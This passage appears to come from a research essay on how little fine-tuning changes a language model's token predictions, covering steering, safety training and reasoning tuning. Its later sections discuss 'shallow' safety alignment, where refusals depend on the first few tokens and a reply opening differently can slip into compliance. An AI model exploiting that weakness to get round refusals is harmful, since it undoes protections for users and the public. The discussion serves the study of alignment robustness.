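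Shen and colleagues also report that the disagreement coincides with the base model's uncertainty. This is partly because they measure disagreement by cross-entropy, which equals the base model's uncertainty plus its KL divergence from the reasoning model. The early concentration of disagreement may also be partly an artefact. One of their examples shows the base model repeating itself endlessly, and in such a loop both models would probably agree on the next repetition.

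Their intervention results are stronger evidence. Letting the reasoning model choose about 4% of the tokens, at the points of greatest disagreement, raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 13.0% to 29.1%. That beat letting it choose a random 25% of the tokens (26.4%) or the first 25% (25.7%). With 13% of the tokens replaced at well-chosen points, the small base model reached 52.4%, above the 43.4% of a reasoning model its own size. This last comparison favors the base model, because the reasoning model guiding it was 13 times larger and scored 78.1% alone. In a fairer test with two Llama models of 8 billion weights each, replacing about 20% of the tokens closed 91% of the gap in the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right.

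The disagreement is therefore concentrated whichever model writes the text, though the degree varies between model pairs. The Llama figure is well above the shares of shifted tokens in chat models.

### A small count and a large effect

Counting shifted tokens also treats every shift as equally important. *EOPSA* (2026), a safety training method, compares a model's predictions with those the same model makes under a safety prompt. Safety-related words made up 29.0% of the diverging tokens but accounted for 48.3% of the total KL divergence. The rest were mostly style and grammar words, which individually mattered less.

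The share of tokens that tuning shifts can be a poor measure of its effect. In *The Imitation Game*, GRPO shifted 0.2% of tokens and supervised training 5.5%, yet for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model GRPO improved average accuracy on six reasoning tests by 3.6 points and supervised training by 1.5. The share also leaves out some large changes in probability, because a token counts as shifted only if the base model ranked it below third. If tuning raises a token's probability from 20% to 80%, the position can still count as marginal.

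Supporters of the hypothesis can accept all of this, because their claim is about the kind of change, not its size. But then the low percentages give the hypothesis little support, and it has to rest on the evidence about which words change. The percentages are still useful for steering, since they indicate at how many positions the small pair has to be right.

### Refusals that depend on the opening words

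The most worrying interpretation of these results concerns safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared chat models such as Llama 2 7B Chat with their base versions and argued that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of a response. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes such a model as only pretending to be safe for those few tokens. This matches the finding that "sorry" and "cannot" are among the shifted tokens and that the shift fades as the response gets longer. Even a base model will tend to continue a reply that opens with an apology as a refusal. If the reply opens in some other way, the later predictions may do little to turn it into a refusal.

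If tuning shifts only a few tokens, that is therefore a weakness in the model, whatever it implies about knowledge. It also makes steering delicate, because an error at the first token in the correction from the small tuned and untuned models could turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse.

Shallow refusals may come from particular training methods rather than from alignment itself. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models with rewards that a program can check, and measures the average KL divergence from the base model at each position. On safety prompts the divergence stayed high through the reasoning and the final answer, while on general prompts it stayed very low. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* reports a similarly even spread for a method that repeatedly adjusts a response without retraining the model. Its divergence rose at the first, middle and last positions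 alike. A lasting divergence shows that the later tokens have changed too, but finding out whether they are safer requires tests of behaviour, such as the 330 harmful requests the 2024 paper used to check its models.
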